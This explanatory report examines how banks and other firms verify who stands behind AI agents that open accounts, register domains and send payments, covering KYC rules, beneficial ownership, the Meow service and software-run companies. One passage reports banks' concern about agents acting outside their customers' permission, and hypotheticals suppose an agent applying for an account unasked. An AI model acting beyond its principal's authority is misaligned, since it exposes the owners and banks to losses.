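# Verifying who stands behind AI agents that open accounts, register domains and move money

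## The parties behind an AI agent and what identity checks are for

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as filling in a form or sending a payment, with little or no human input at each step. In 2026 people began giving agents tasks that used to require a human with a passport and a bank login, such as opening a business account or paying an invoice. Banks are legally required to find out who their customers are, and regulators wrote those rules assuming a human would apply. When an agent fills in the application, the bank still has to establish whose application it is and who is responsible for it.

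Suppose Lena, who owns 60% of a small company, tells an agent to open a business bank account for the company, register a domain name for its website and pay a supplier $4,800. The bank gets a complete application, the registrar (the firm that sells domain names) gets an order with a working card, and the supplier gets its money. None of them has spoken to Lena, and they may not know that software acted for her.

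Lena could do much of this today. On 9 April 2026 the US company Meow opened its business accounts to agents. Crawford, who was selling the product, writes in *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (2026) that a customer can have Claude or ChatGPT apply for an account, go through the identity checks, issue cards and set up wire transfers. By default the agent can only request a payment, which a human then approves by text message or in a chat window, and the account number never reaches the AI model. Archetype, an investment firm, tried the service and reports in *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026) that after a single prompt the agent read Meow's instructions and worked through the application, and the human had nothing to do until the step with the verification documents.

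### How much of this already happens

The best figures on how ordinary bank customers use AI come from Britain. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, asked Sheldon Mills to review how AI will affect retail finance. Between 21 and 29 April 2026, the research firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 people with a day-to-day bank account for that review. Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research* reports that 92% of them do at least one personal-finance task, and that 16% of that group use AI for one. Of these AI users, 72% have it summarise or explain things and 61% ask it what to do, but only 14% give it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software. That 14% is roughly a hundred respondents, or about 2% of those who do any personal-finance task, and many of the kinds of access counted here don't let the AI make payments.

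Many more people say they would use an AI agent than use one now. Yonder showed each respondent one of five imagined services in three versions. 36% said they would definitely or probably use a version that only makes recommendations. The share fell to 30% for a version that asks permission before each action, and to 20% for one that acts alone within goals the customer has set. Retail Banker International says that 20% represents 11 million UK adults.

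The 11 million figure is uncertain, because only 4% of respondents said they would "definitely" use the autonomous version. Just 13% would give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, which such a service would probably need. Moving money was also the least popular use, with 16% willing to leave it to an autonomous AI, compared with 24% for managing insurance. People who had already used AI were more willing to use the autonomous version (28%), so the number may well rise. All the respondents answered as private consumers, whereas Lena's errand is for a company.

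The numbers are much larger in China. Alipay, the payment company, announced in February 2026 that its AI Pay service had passed 120 million transactions in one week, which its owner, Ant Group (2026), dates to 5–11 February. In a footnote in *The Mills Review*, Sheldon Mills (2026) writes that the service handled 120 million "agent-initiated" transactions and served 100 million users in a single week. This combines two separate milestones, because Ant reported the 100 million users as a running total reached on 23 February, twelve days after that week ended.

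These transactions were largely for drinks. Ant's examples are bubble tea, coffee and cinema tickets, and Alipay describes users chatting with Alibaba's Qwen app until it places a food order. According to Deep News' *Alipay's AI Payment Service Processes Over 120 Million Transactions*, use took off after the Qwen app launched a free-order promotion for the Spring Festival. The pace then slowed. Around May, Electronic Payments International reported 300 million AI Pay transactions since launch, which the service would have reached in under three weeks at the February rate. Payments through agents can therefore reach very high volumes, at least inside one company's system. But someone who chats with an app until it orders a coffee has delegated far less than Lena has, and Alipay already knows that person as an account holder.

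### Principal, operator, developer, relying party

Lena's case has more parties in it than it seems to.

The principal is the person or company on whose behalf the agent acts. Here that is the company and not Lena: the account will carry the company's name, and the company owes the supplier. Lena gives the instruction, presumably as a director. (Owning 60% of a company does not by itself entitle anyone to sign for it.)

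The operator is the person or company that runs the agent and can stop it. If the agent runs on the office laptop, the company is both operator and principal, and Lena can stop the agent by closing the lid. If she subscribes to a bookkeeping service that runs agents on its own servers, the service is the operator. She can complain or cancel, but she can't stop the agent herself. *The Mills Review* uses a related term, "deployer", for an organisation that implements and uses an AI system in its operations or consumer services. The term suits the bookkeeping service well but is a poor fit for the laptop case.

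The model developer is the firm that trained the AI model the agent runs on. It may know almost nothing about Lena's errand. It can also be the operator, as when she uses an agent that OpenAI or Anthropic hosts itself.

The relying party is whoever must decide whether to deal with the agent. Lena's errands involve three of them, the bank, the registrar and the supplier, and they run very different risks. A supplier that receives $4,800 for a real invoice has little reason to care who made the payment, but a bank that opens an account for the wrong person may have to answer to a regulator.

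One party can hold several of these roles, and some combinations nearly eliminate the identity problem. A bank that offers its own assistant to logged-in customers is both operator and relying party, so it already knows which software is acting. The problem is harder when the roles are split among more parties. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists a wallet operator as a separate party and describes layered delegation, in which a firm delegates to an agent that relies on a model, a data supplier, a wallet or another agent, each with its own dependencies. Suppose Lena's agent passes the domain purchase to a second agent that a web-hosting company runs. The principal is still Lena's company, but the operator of the agent at the registrar's checkout is now the hosting company, which she may never have heard of.

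Gong defines a financial agent by its power to create or discharge obligations, rather than mainly by how clever it is. A simple script that can move assets may therefore qualify, while a very capable chatbot that cannot commit anyone to anything does not. For a bank worried about losses, this definition is probably more useful than one based on how much planning the software does.

### What a bank does, in order

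Know your customer (KYC) is the legal duty of financial firms to identify their customers, verify who they are and understand the relationship. Regulators mostly call these duties "customer due diligence". For Lena's company, the process goes roughly like this.

1. The bank identifies the customer. The minimum that Moody's' *KYC in context* lists for US firms is a name, an address, a date of birth (for a human) and an identification number. An agent can type all of that.
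2. The bank verifies the details against something the applicant cannot simply make up, such as a company registration, a passport or a database record. Archetype's agent got as far as this step before it needed a human.
3. The bank finds the beneficial owners, meaning the humans who ultimately own or control the company, and verifies them too. With 60%, Lena is one. The bank depends heavily on what the company tells it: in FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) puts the job of naming the ultimate owners on the company itself.
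4. The bank screens the names against sanctions lists, the official lists of people and organisations with whom a government forbids dealings. Many firms search for political office-holders and bad press at the same time.
5. The bank monitors the account. NCUA's *Customer Due Diligence*, from the US regulator of credit unions, describes the groundwork: the bank learns enough about the nature and purpose of the relationship to build a risk profile, watches for transactions that look suspicious, and updates its information as the risk requires.
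6. The bank reports what looks suspicious to the authorities. It does not have to prove a crime first.

FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* groups most of this into four core requirements: verify customers, verify the owners of companies, understand the customer relationship, and keep monitoring and reporting. Sanctions screening is not on the list because it comes from a separate body of law, which bars all American businesses, not only banks, from dealing with a person the government has blocked.

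Agents may first cause trouble at step 5. A risk profile is a guess about what is normal for a customer, and banks have based their idea of normal on human behavior. Forty small payments at three in the morning would look odd coming from a florist, but they might be routine for the florist's AI purchasing agent.

### Why the duty exists, and who escapes it

The duty exists to stop people from moving dirty money anonymously. When FinCEN issued its due diligence rule in 2016, US banks did not have to know who owned or controlled the companies that banked with them, so criminals and corrupt officials could use companies to hide their identities. FinCEN expected the ownership check to help investigators, make sanctions harder to evade, improve banks' understanding of their own risk and support tax collection. All of these aims concern tracing money to a person. KYC was not designed to protect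 Lena from a bad payment or to check whether whoever sits at the keyboard has permission to be there, so it would be a little unfair to fault it for doing neither.

The international template is Recommendation 10 of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards. Countries write it into their own law, and it does not bind firms directly. Moody's finds the EU, US and UK versions closely aligned on what a firm has to check. They differ on which firms have to do the checking. According to ACAMS Today, a magazine for compliance staff, the US due diligence rule covers only banks, securities brokers and dealers, mutual funds, and certain brokers in commodities and futures. Other US financial businesses, such as money transmitters, have anti-money-laundering duties but do not have to do this ownership check. The UK and EU rules also cover accountants,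 tax advisers, lawyers doing certain kinds of work, crypto exchanges and parts of the art market.

None of these lists includes the registrar that sells Lena her domain, an ordinary supplier, the developer of the AI model, or a service that merely runs agents for other people. Of her three errands, only opening the bank account triggers the full sequence, and the $4,800 payment is scrutinized because it leaves from that account. If the agent had paid from a self-custodied wallet, a cryptocurrency wallet whose keys the user or the agent holds with no firm in between, there might have been no KYC on the paying side. Gong expects agents to do their early experimenting in that part of finance largely because its wallets and public ledgers already let software transact without onboarding.

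The US rule may also change. On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed three amendments, which Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) summarises. The first would expressly allow banks to ask for extra information about beneficial owners where it helps with risk. The second would specify what banks must collect about each owner. The third would make permanent an existing relief that spares banks from identifying and verifying a company's owners again each time the company opens another account. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, according to the FDIC (2026), the US deposit insurer. None of the amendments is about software, but the third affects companies whose agents open accounts. If Lena's agent opens a second and third account at the same bank over the next two months, the new accounts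 alone will not prompt anyone to check again who owns the company.

### Five questions that people run together

Much of the confusion about agents and identity comes from treating several questions as one. It helps to pull them apart on Lena's case.

| Question | Lena's case | Does KYC answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | The company | Yes, where a firm has the duty |
| Who owns or controls the customer? | Lena, through her 60%, and anyone else with enough ownership or control | Yes, for firms under the ownership rules |
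| Which software is acting? | One particular agent, running on the office laptop | No |
| What may it do? | Open one account, register one domain, pay one supplier $4,800 | In part: UK and international rules have the bank check the authority of a person who acts for a customer |
| Who bears a loss? | The company, the bank, the operator or the supplier | No |

The legal meaning of "customer" gets complicated when no human fills in the form, but in the ordinary case banks are good at the top two rows. They are struggling with the next two. In October 2026, Madison Mills of Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that major US banks were finding third-party agents inside customer accounts. Usually the customer had handed over a username and password, which most banks forbid. The banks had done their KYC and knew whose accounts these were, but one bank executive said it was hard to tell agents apart,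 or to tell an agent with the customer's permission from one without it. Several banks have responded by restricting outside agents, and most allow read-only access or are moving that way. The report relies largely on unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms, so it is unclear how many agents have acted outside their instructions. There is better evidence that banks struggle to identify agents and confirm their permission.

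The industry calls checks on the agent itself "know your agent". *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the president of Ant Digital Technologies described this as the next compliance challenge for financial firms. The older checks would still be needed, because an agent could have a valid digital identity, with a serial number and a signature on every message, and still be working for a shell company whose owner has never been identified.

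Customers seem to understand the question of loss least. Yonder asked what people could do if they took investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool such as ChatGPT and it went wrong. Only 40% knew that they would have no formal route to redress. Among those who already use AI for their own finances, 41% picked at least one protection that does not exist. This evidence is indirect because the survey question was about advice, not payments, but the same people are probably no better informed about software that spends their money.

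Suppose Lena's agent misreads the invoice and sends $48,000. The bank knows which business is its customer and who owns it. Even if the bank can also show which agent sent the payment and that Lena had allowed $4,800, the money has still left the account. Who bears the loss depends on payment law and contracts, which identity checks don't change.

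## Who is the customer when an agent fills in the application

Lena's company is the bank's customer, even though her agent fills in the form. For US banks, FinCEN defines a customer as a person that opens a new account. An account is a formal banking relationship, such as a deposit account, a loan or a safe-deposit box, and doesn't include one-off services like cashing a check or wiring money. "Person" covers individuals, corporations, partnerships, trusts and anything else with legal personality. US law gives software no legal personality, so the agent can't be the customer.

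It is harder to say what the bank has to find out about the people connected to that company, and how it can do so when they deal with the bank through software.

### What the bank must collect, and what it must believe

The customer identification rule, published on eCFR, the US government's online text of federal regulations, as *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, requires a bank at minimum to get basic identifying details before it opens an account. A company must give a physical business address, and a US company must also give its taxpayer number. The bank can verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time after opening the account. For a company, it can rely on documents that show the company exists, such as certified articles of incorporation, and it can also check references with other banks or contact the customer. The bank also needs a procedure for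 customers who never appear in person, which covers every online application, whether or not an agent fills it in. Brokers and mutual funds have similar rules, and the 2025 stablecoin law places the same kind of duty on stablecoin issuers.

The bank must form a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity, which is a softer standard than proof. In FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements*, a set of answers from 2004 and 2005, the banking agencies wrote that a bank need not establish the accuracy of every item of information, only of enough to support that belief. If the bank can't form the belief, its procedures must specify when to refuse the account, how the customer may use it while the bank tries to verify their identity, when to close it and when to file a suspicious activity report.

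For a business account, the bank's belief is about the company. Suppose someone copies the articles of incorporation and the tax letter from Lena's laptop and has their own agent apply. The documents are genuine and the company exists, so a bank could reasonably believe that it knows who the company is. The US identification rule requires the bank to look into individuals with authority over the account, including signatories, only when it can't verify the company any other way. For an ordinary registered company, then, the rule doesn't require the bank to check who submitted the application. FinCEN's separate ownership rule would still require the bank to identify Lena, so the thief would have to get past that check too.

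### The civic club and the power of attorney

The second part of FinCEN's definition of a customer seems to fit AI agents. When an individual opens an account for someone who lacks legal capacity, such as a minor, or for an entity that is not a legal person, such as a civic club, that individual is the customer. Meow's customers might seem to be doing this, since the prompt that Meow (2026) suggests they paste into their AI assistant asks for a checking account "for my AI agent". If an agent is an entity that is not a legal person, the human who opens an account for it is the customer, and the bank knows whose identity to verify.

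That is a sensible result, but the provision adds very little, because an account "for" a piece of software is really for the software's owner, who would be the customer anyway. Software also probably isn't an "entity" in the sense that a club is, because a club is a group of people. And the provision doesn't fit Lena's case. It covers an individual who opens an account for something that isn't a legal person, but her agent is not an individual, and it is opening an account for a company, which is a legal person.

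The power of attorney is a better comparison. The agencies' guidance says that when someone uses a power of attorney to open an account for a competent adult, the holder of the power is "merely an agent" and the customer is the named owner of the account. If a human with signed legal authority doesn't become the customer, software presumably doesn't either. The same guidance treats a schoolchild who opens a savings account through a classroom program as the bank's customer, and the bank can verify the child's identity from a student card or a teacher's word. Being a customer therefore depends on personhood rather than competence, so even the most capable AI model cannot be one.

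This probably settles the ordinary case, where a real company has asked for the account. It is less clear whether the company has opened an account if the agent applies without being asked to, say because Lena told it to "sort out our finances" and it decided that a second bank would be useful.

One answer in the guidance concerns pension administrators, who sometimes have to move money into accounts in the names of former employees they can't find. The agencies decided that the former employee has not opened an account until he or she contacts the bank and claims the money. By analogy, Lena's company would not have opened the second account until someone there claimed it. But the agencies limited that answer to pension transfers, so it is only a hint of how they would treat her company.

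The legal question is simpler when no person is behind the agent. There is then no customer whose identity the bank could form a belief about, so the bank should refuse the application, though it may not notice that the agent is acting for nobody.

### Checking the person who acts for the customer

Under the Financial Action Task Force's international standards, banks should identify any person who purports to act for a customer, and verify both that person's identity and their authority to act (interpretive note to Recommendation 10). The US identification rule has no such duty. Regulation 28(10) of the UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 imposes the duty on firms and requires them to verify the person's identity from a reliable source independent of both that person and the customer. The EU's Regulation 2024/1624, which applies from July 2027, includes the same duty among its basic due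 diligence measures. Until then, EU countries apply a similar duty from an earlier directive.

All of these texts refer to a "person". If that word is read literally, a bank has nobody to identify when software submits the application, so the check doesn't apply. It would be odd if a company could avoid the check just by having software send the form that its finance director used to sign.

On the better reading, the bank checks whoever instructed the software. A company can't decide anything by itself, so a human with authority must have decided to apply, and the agent delivered that decision much as a fax machine would have. A UK bank would therefore verify Lena's identity and look for evidence that she is a director or otherwise has power to act for the company, since her 60% stake doesn't give her that power.

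If a bookkeeping service runs the agent, the service may also be a person purporting to act for the company. It is a legal person, and an accountant who opened the account by hand would clearly be one purporting to act. A firm that only rents out the server probably wouldn't be. The line between the two is unsettled and may depend on who decides when to apply and what to write.

But moving the check to Lena leaves a gap. When a human assistant applies for the company, the assistant is A, and the bank has to verify that the company authorised the assistant. When software applies, Lena is A, so the bank confirms that she exists and can act for the company, but nothing in these texts plainly requires it to confirm that she told this agent to apply. A careful bank can ask her, but if it doesn't, an agent that someone else controls could apply in her name even if the bank has done everything the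 regulation spells out.

The US doesn't have much of an existing check to extend to AI agents, so banks rely on their own practice and contracts. Chase's *Get ready to open your business checking account* lists the people who need to be present when an account is opened. For a sole proprietorship under a power of attorney, that person is "the agent", meaning a human agent.

### What Meow's agent does and where Lena must act

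Meow is the best-documented case of an agent opening an account. The company has published a walkthrough by its chief executive, *How to Open a Business Bank Account with an AI Agent* (Arvanaghi, 2026). The agent connects through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI models to outside software, and then works through the application in a chat. Ant International also introduced a business account in September 2026 that agents can use under set permissions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026).

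| Stage | What Meow gets | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | An email address and a six-digit code sent to it | Lena copies the code into the chat |
| Company details | Legal name, type of company, tax number, state, address, industry | The agent reads them from her documents and asks for what is missing |
| Applicant's details | Her name, the purpose of the account, answers to any extra questions | Lena answers, the agent submits, and she rechecks a summary |
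| Documents | Tax-number letter, articles of incorporation, photo ID for each authorised signer | Lena drags the files into the chat and the agent uploads them |
| Owners and signers | Email, role and percentage for each | Lena answers and the agent submits |
| Legal agreements | Acceptance of the terms | Lena, in her own browser |
| Identity check | Personal details, and possibly a photo of her ID or a selfie | Lena, on a page run by Plaid, an outside verification firm |
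| Review | The finished application | Meow, usually within 48 hours |

Anyone who owns 25% or more counts as an owner at the fifth stage. Accounts opened using an AI agent get the same review as any other, according to Meow's *How do I open a bank account using an AI agent* (2026).

By June the agent did more of this alone. In *The One-Prompt Business*, Arvanaghi (2026) describes the agent fetching the emailed code itself and says only two steps stay human "by design". These are the Plaid check, now described as a Social Security number, a driver's license and a selfie, and the review of what the agent may do with the money. He doesn't mention the legal agreements, so it is unclear whether a human still has to accept them.

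The account belongs to the company. Archetype, which disclosed that it is an investor in Meow, wrote that the agent "isn't the legal account holder". Meow's *Terms of Service* (2026) accept only legal entities and exclude consumers and sole proprietors. The account "for my AI agent" in the suggested prompt is therefore an account for a company that uses an agent.

Meow isn't a bank either. Meow's *Form a business and bank account with your AI agent* names Grasshopper Bank as the provider of the banking services, and the terms of September 2026 add Cross River Bank. Under Cross River Bank's *Business Deposit Account Agreement*, the contract is between the depositor and the bank, and Meow performs certain services on the bank's behalf. The bank therefore has the duty to identify the customer. US rules let a bank rely on another firm's identity checks, and so shift some of the responsibility,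 only if that firm is a financial institution with its own federal regulator and anti-money-laundering program. Meow says it is not a financial institution. The bank can still have Meow and Plaid carry out the checks, but it is most likely responsible for anything they miss.

By default, the agent can only read the account and request payments. Lena has to switch on wires, ordinary bank transfers and card spending one by one, each with a daily cap and a limit per transaction. It is less clear how much human approval is still required after that. Arvanaghi writes in one passage of his June guide that a human must approve every movement of funds on the dashboard, and in another that only transactions above a threshold set by the customer need approval. Archetype describes a range of settings with "full agent autonomy" at one end. The default looks cautious, but a customer can probably loosen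 it considerably.

If Lena approves a payment in the chat window, her approval is weaker evidence of a human decision than a click on Meow's dashboard, because the approval passes through the same software that requested the payment.

Grasshopper Bank is more careful with its own service. Its *Programmatic Data Access Beta Program Agreement* lets a customer connect an AI agent directly to the bank, but only to read data. The agent can't start a payment or change anything, and the bank would want a separate agreement with extra security controls before allowing that. So an agent may be able to request a wire from a Grasshopper account through Meow but only view the balance through the bank's own connection.

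### The company's claims against its documents

At launch Crawford wrote that an agent can "complete KYC", but according to Meow's own instructions, the agent gathers the information and sends the link, then waits while a human completes the identity check. Press coverage went further. The Next Web wrote "no human required to initiate any action" in *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents*, though a human types the first prompt. In *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money*, the Miami Herald repeated that the agent completes the identity checks and added "No dashboard. No login."

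Archetype's retelling also gives a shorter time, about a minute for the whole flow. Arvanaghi says the identity check alone takes three to five minutes and the account is typically ready within two days.

Meow's pages don't make clear whether an agent can also create the company. The Miami Herald article of 29 May describes the agent forming a company and getting its tax number. Eleven days later, Arvanaghi wrote that fully automated formation "doesn't exist yet" because the filing services still need a human to work through their web forms. Meow's undated *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* contradicts this. Meow may have added the feature after June.

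Meow's terms of service do not match its invitation to agents. Clause 10.3 forbids customers to access the service with any "software, tool, agent, device, or mechanism" other than software or search agents that Meow provides, and Claude and ChatGPT are not Meow's software. The clause could be read to allow them because they connect through a server that Meow does provide, and its wording about spiders and crawlers suggests that a lawyer wrote it with web scrapers in mind. But Meow left the clause in place when it updated the terms in September, more than five months after it began inviting agents in. A customer in a dispute with Meow might have to argue about what the clause means.

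Other clauses show that the drafters were thinking of humans. A customer may give its login only to "individuals" it has authorised. Anyone acting for the company must have authority to bind it and be at least 18, which no AI model is yet. If "anyone" means any human, the clause applies to Lena and not to the agent, as does the UK regulation on its better reading. Meow's *Developer API Addendum* (2025) makes the company responsible for all activity that uses its access keys, including what its software does.

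### Checks that expect a human at the screen

In *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Pape (2026) reported that two industry leaders think banks did not build their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. At account opening, these controls include a face check, emailed codes, signals from the applicant's device, a declaration that the answers are true, and consent to the terms. An agent that fills in the application weakens some of these controls much more than others.

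A live face match is the strongest check. The software compares a selfie with the photo on an identity document and looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera. If it works, it shows that Lena was there at that moment with her license, but not that she read the application or that the agent that filled it in was hers. At Meow, she can do the check separately from the application, later or on another device, because Plaid also emails the link. Someone could talk Lena into taking the selfie by saying it was for something else. Faked faces are also a risk. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN, banking agencies release FAQs on digital credentials, customer ID* (2026) mentions an industry report from March on attacks that use generative AI against identity checks.

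An emailed code, which is supposed to show that the applicant controls the mailbox, does much worse. Meow publishes two short commands that let an agent start a sign-up, one for the address and one for the code. If the agent can read Lena's mail, the code proves that the agent has access to her mailbox, and Lena may never see the message. The same would be true of a code sent by text if the agent can read the messages on her phone.

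A bank may learn nothing from device and typing signals when an agent fills in the application. Fraud teams look at whether they have seen the applicant's phone or laptop before, where it seems to be, and how the person types, pastes and moves the mouse. An application that arrives through Meow's connector contains no typing by Lena, and the machine that sends it may be a server in a data center. The bank can ignore the missing signals, which makes it easier for a fraudster's script to get through, or it can treat every agent as suspicious. Gorelov warns in *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'* that the same problem arises once an agent starts moving money.

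The application also includes a declaration that the answers are true, which is useful mainly because the bank can hold someone to it. Meow's walkthrough handles this fairly well, since Claude shows the applicant a summary and asks her to check it before going on. But suppose the agent misreads a document and puts Lena's share at 16%, and the applicant approves the summary without looking. The bank now has a false statement that nobody knowingly made. Penalties for lying to a bank generally require that someone knew the statement was false, so they do little to deter this kind of error.

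Consent to terms is partly a solved problem. Most US states have adopted a uniform law on electronic transactions under which software can form a contract even if no human reviewed what it did. An agent's click can therefore bind Lena's company, at least if the company used the agent for that purpose. But the click doesn't show that a human saw the terms, and a bank may want evidence of that if it later relies on an unusual clause. *Building Responsible AI Agents*, by Melcher, Culp and Harned, advises developers to work with platforms on technology that shows the terms to the human user and logs the acceptance. Meow's April walkthrough does at least the first of these by sending the applicant to a browser to accept the terms.

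### Could an agent present a digital ID?

A digital identity document might replace the license photo and perhaps the selfie. On 8 September 2026, FinCEN and the federal banking agencies explained how such documents fit the identification rule, in FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Treatment of Verifiable Digital Credentials*. The FAQs define a verifiable digital credential as a set of data about an individual that the issuer signs digitally, that cryptography ties to one device, and that the user must unlock with something they know, such as a PIN, or with a face or fingerprint.

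The fourth feature is that the data must concern an individual. That limits the credential's use for Lena, because the bank's customer is her company. A mobile driver's license can't show that the company exists. It could help the bank verify Lena as an owner, though the agencies wrote only about customers who are natural persons.

For those customers, a bank may accept an unexpired government-issued credential as it would a plastic license, in person or online, but it doesn't have to. The credential must show nationality or residence and have a photograph or similar safeguard. The bank must still reasonably believe that it knows the customer's true identity, and it must take any sign of fraud into account.

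Private credentials get less trust. A week after the FAQs came out, Singal (2026) reported in *Proof’s VDC launch brings together banking regulation, reusable identity and AI agents* on a private credential that lets consumers verify their identity once and reuse the result at participating organisations. A bank that accepts such a credential is responsible for making sure that the issuer authenticates people as strictly as the bank would.

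The FAQs don't mention AI agents. An agent can't have such a credential of its own, because it is not an individual, but it could relay data from Lena's. On reaching the identity step, the agent would send a request to her phone. She would unlock the credential with her face, and the agent would pass the signed data to the bank. That seems compatible with the FAQs, and it gives the bank decent evidence that Lena took part.

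A PIN is more of a problem, because if the agent runs on the device that holds the credential and Lena has told it the PIN, it might be able to present her license while she is asleep. The agencies' definition accepts either a PIN or a fingerprint, and it doesn't require the credential to carry a record of how the user unlocked it, so the bank may be unable to tell whether Lena or her agent presented the license.

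## Who is the beneficial owner of a company run by an agent

Once the bank knows that Lena's company is the customer, it has to find the company's beneficial owners. The legal definitions are all written on the assumption that a company has human beneficial owners, as most do. They are harder to apply when an agent chooses a company's suppliers and pays them. One law professor has argued that a US company could keep operating with no human owners or managers.

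### Ownership and control

The US test, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, has two parts. The ownership part covers each individual who directly or indirectly owns 25% or more of the company's equity. The control part covers one individual with "significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" the company, such as its chief executive or treasurer. No more than four people can own 25% each, so the bank records between one and five names. If Lena runs the company and nobody else owns 25% or more, the bank records only her name.

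Suppose Lena's company, of which she owns 60%, buys 45% of a bakery, and her agent applies for an account in the bakery's name. Her indirect share of the bakery is 0.60 × 0.45 = 27%, so the bakery must name her. Holdings through different companies add up. In a FinCEN example, Betty owns 20% of a customer through one company and 16⅔% through another. Her total of 36⅔% makes her a beneficial owner, while Carl, who has only 16⅔%, isn't one.

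Multiplying ownership shares can also leave out people who have control. If Lena's company had bought 40% of the bakery, her share would be 24% and she would not count under the US ownership test, even though her majority in the parent normally lets her decide how to vote the whole 40%. The UK and EU rules would still cover her because they also apply to people who control the parent.

| Rules | Ownership | Control | If that finds nobody |
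|---|---|---|---|
| US | 25% or more of the equity | One senior individual, in every case | The company still names the control person |
| Financial Action Task Force | A controlling interest, with 25% as an example | Anyone who controls the company by other means | The senior managing official |
| UK | More than 25% of shares or votes | Anyone who ultimately controls the company or its management | The senior person responsible for managing the company |
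| EU, from July 2027 | 25% or more of shares, votes or other ownership interest | Anyone who controls the company by other means | All senior managing officials, but not as beneficial owners |

The thresholds differ slightly. Four founders with exactly 25% each are all beneficial owners in the US, but in the UK their shareholdings alone don't make any of them one. For companies that use agents, the control column matters more. A US company has to name only one person who controls it, even if three others also do. The other rules require companies to name everyone who has that kind of control.

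The bank must verify that each named person is real, and a photocopy of a driver's license can be enough. FinCEN says the bank need not investigate the ownership structure. The bank can rely on the information the company's representative provides unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on that information. The US rule requires an individual to certify the answers "to the best of the individual's knowledge". An agent can add up the shareholdings, but on the rule's plain wording it can't certify them.

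### When the agent makes the decisions

Suppose Lena now lets the agent run the company. It reorders stock, sets prices and pays invoices, and she reads a summary once a month. The agent can't be the control person, because the rule requires an individual. FinCEN expects a high-level official who is responsible for how the organization is run and has access to information about its daily operations. Lena still fits that description, because she is responsible for the company and can look at anything the agent does. The rule doesn't require her to make the decisions herself, and a chief executive who left everything to a human deputy would also fit.

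That seems the right answer, since Lena is the person an investigator would want to talk to. But suppose a consultant, Marco, wrote the agent's instructions and can change them whenever he likes, including which suppliers it prefers and when it pays them. Marco owns no shares and holds no office. The company's form accurately names Lena under both limbs, and the bank verifies her identity, but Marco doesn't appear anywhere, even though he directs most of the company's money.

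Nobody has lied here. Lena owns the company and can fire Marco, so she isn't one of the "nominees" or "straw men" that FinCEN tells companies not to name. The US form has no line for Marco. Under the UK and EU rules, he might count as someone who controls the company by other means if Lena has in practice handed the business over to him. He probably doesn't if he only provides a service that she supervises and could cancel at any time. How much power over an agent amounts to power over the company is untested.

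Outsiders steered companies long before there were agents, but a human treasurer who took orders from Marco would know about it and could tell the police. When Marco steers an agent, the evidence is in its instructions and logs, which the bank doesn't normally see. A bank could partly address this by asking who can change the agent's instructions. US rules allow it to ask for more names than the minimum, including more than one person with managerial control, but don't require it to.

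The fallback in the last column of the table is weaker still. If five founders own 20% each and none of them controls the company alone, the international standard has the bank identify the senior managing official, roughly whoever runs the company day to day. The US rule has much the same result because it requires a control person in every case. This gives the bank someone to contact but doesn't tell it who profits from the company or who could overrule that official. The preamble to the EU regulation states that senior managing officials named in this way are not the beneficial owners. If an agent manages the company, the official may just be whoever held the title when the form was due.

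Some US customers will give the bank the name of only one person, the one who controls them. Nonprofit corporations don't have to name anyone else. If a trust owns 25% or more of a company, the trustee counts as the owner. FinCEN accepts that the trustee may be a law firm or a bank, in which case the ownership requirement doesn't identify a human.

### Bayern's company without members

The limited liability company, or LLC, is a US business form whose owners are called members. Its internal rules are in a private contract, the operating agreement. Bayern's *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* first suggested that an LLC with no members could give legal form to software that already does business on its own account. Bayern's *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) defends the idea against critics. The argument has five premises.

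1. One person can form an LLC and be its only member. Nobody disputes this today, although lawyers once regarded one-owner companies as a loophole.
2. The operating agreement can commit the company to doing whatever a particular piece of software decides. Such an agreement might be too vague to enforce, but Bayern answers that courts enforce vaguer ones and that the drafter can be as precise as necessary.
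3. The company can own the software and the machines it runs on. This is also uncontroversial.
4. The founder can then resign, and the company carries on with no members.
5. Other states will accept the result, because the law of the state where a company was formed governs its internal affairs. One willing state is therefore enough.

If all five hold, the software can buy a house or sign a contract through the company without acting for any human, though it is not a legal person. The company would still have to obey the law, and other people could sue it.

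Most of the dispute is about premise 4. Under the uniform LLC act, a model text that many states have adopted in some form, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern replies that this is a default rule, which the operating agreement can change. Virginia's statute doesn't set a default time limit. Even after dissolution, a company continues to exist while someone settles its affairs, which can take years.

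The main critic is Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*. By Bayern's account, the objection relies heavily on definitions. New York law, for example, defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so a company that has lost its last member would no longer be an LLC. Bayern points out that the same statute lists situations in which a company survives without members. Bayern's reading of the text seems stronger. But legislatures wrote such provisions for limited purposes, such as "shelf" companies set up for later use, and Bayern concedes that these are different from a company that software runs indefinitely. A court could therefore allow a company to go without members for a short time but not permanently.

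Scherer also expects courts to find the arrangement absurd. Bayern asks how the question would reach a court. In his example, a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbors find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. It isn't clear what legal wrong the neighbors have suffered, or who should get the house if the court dissolves the company. This is a good argument against undoing past deals, but a less convincing one for letting the company continue, because a judge could leave the sale alone and still order someone to wind the company up.

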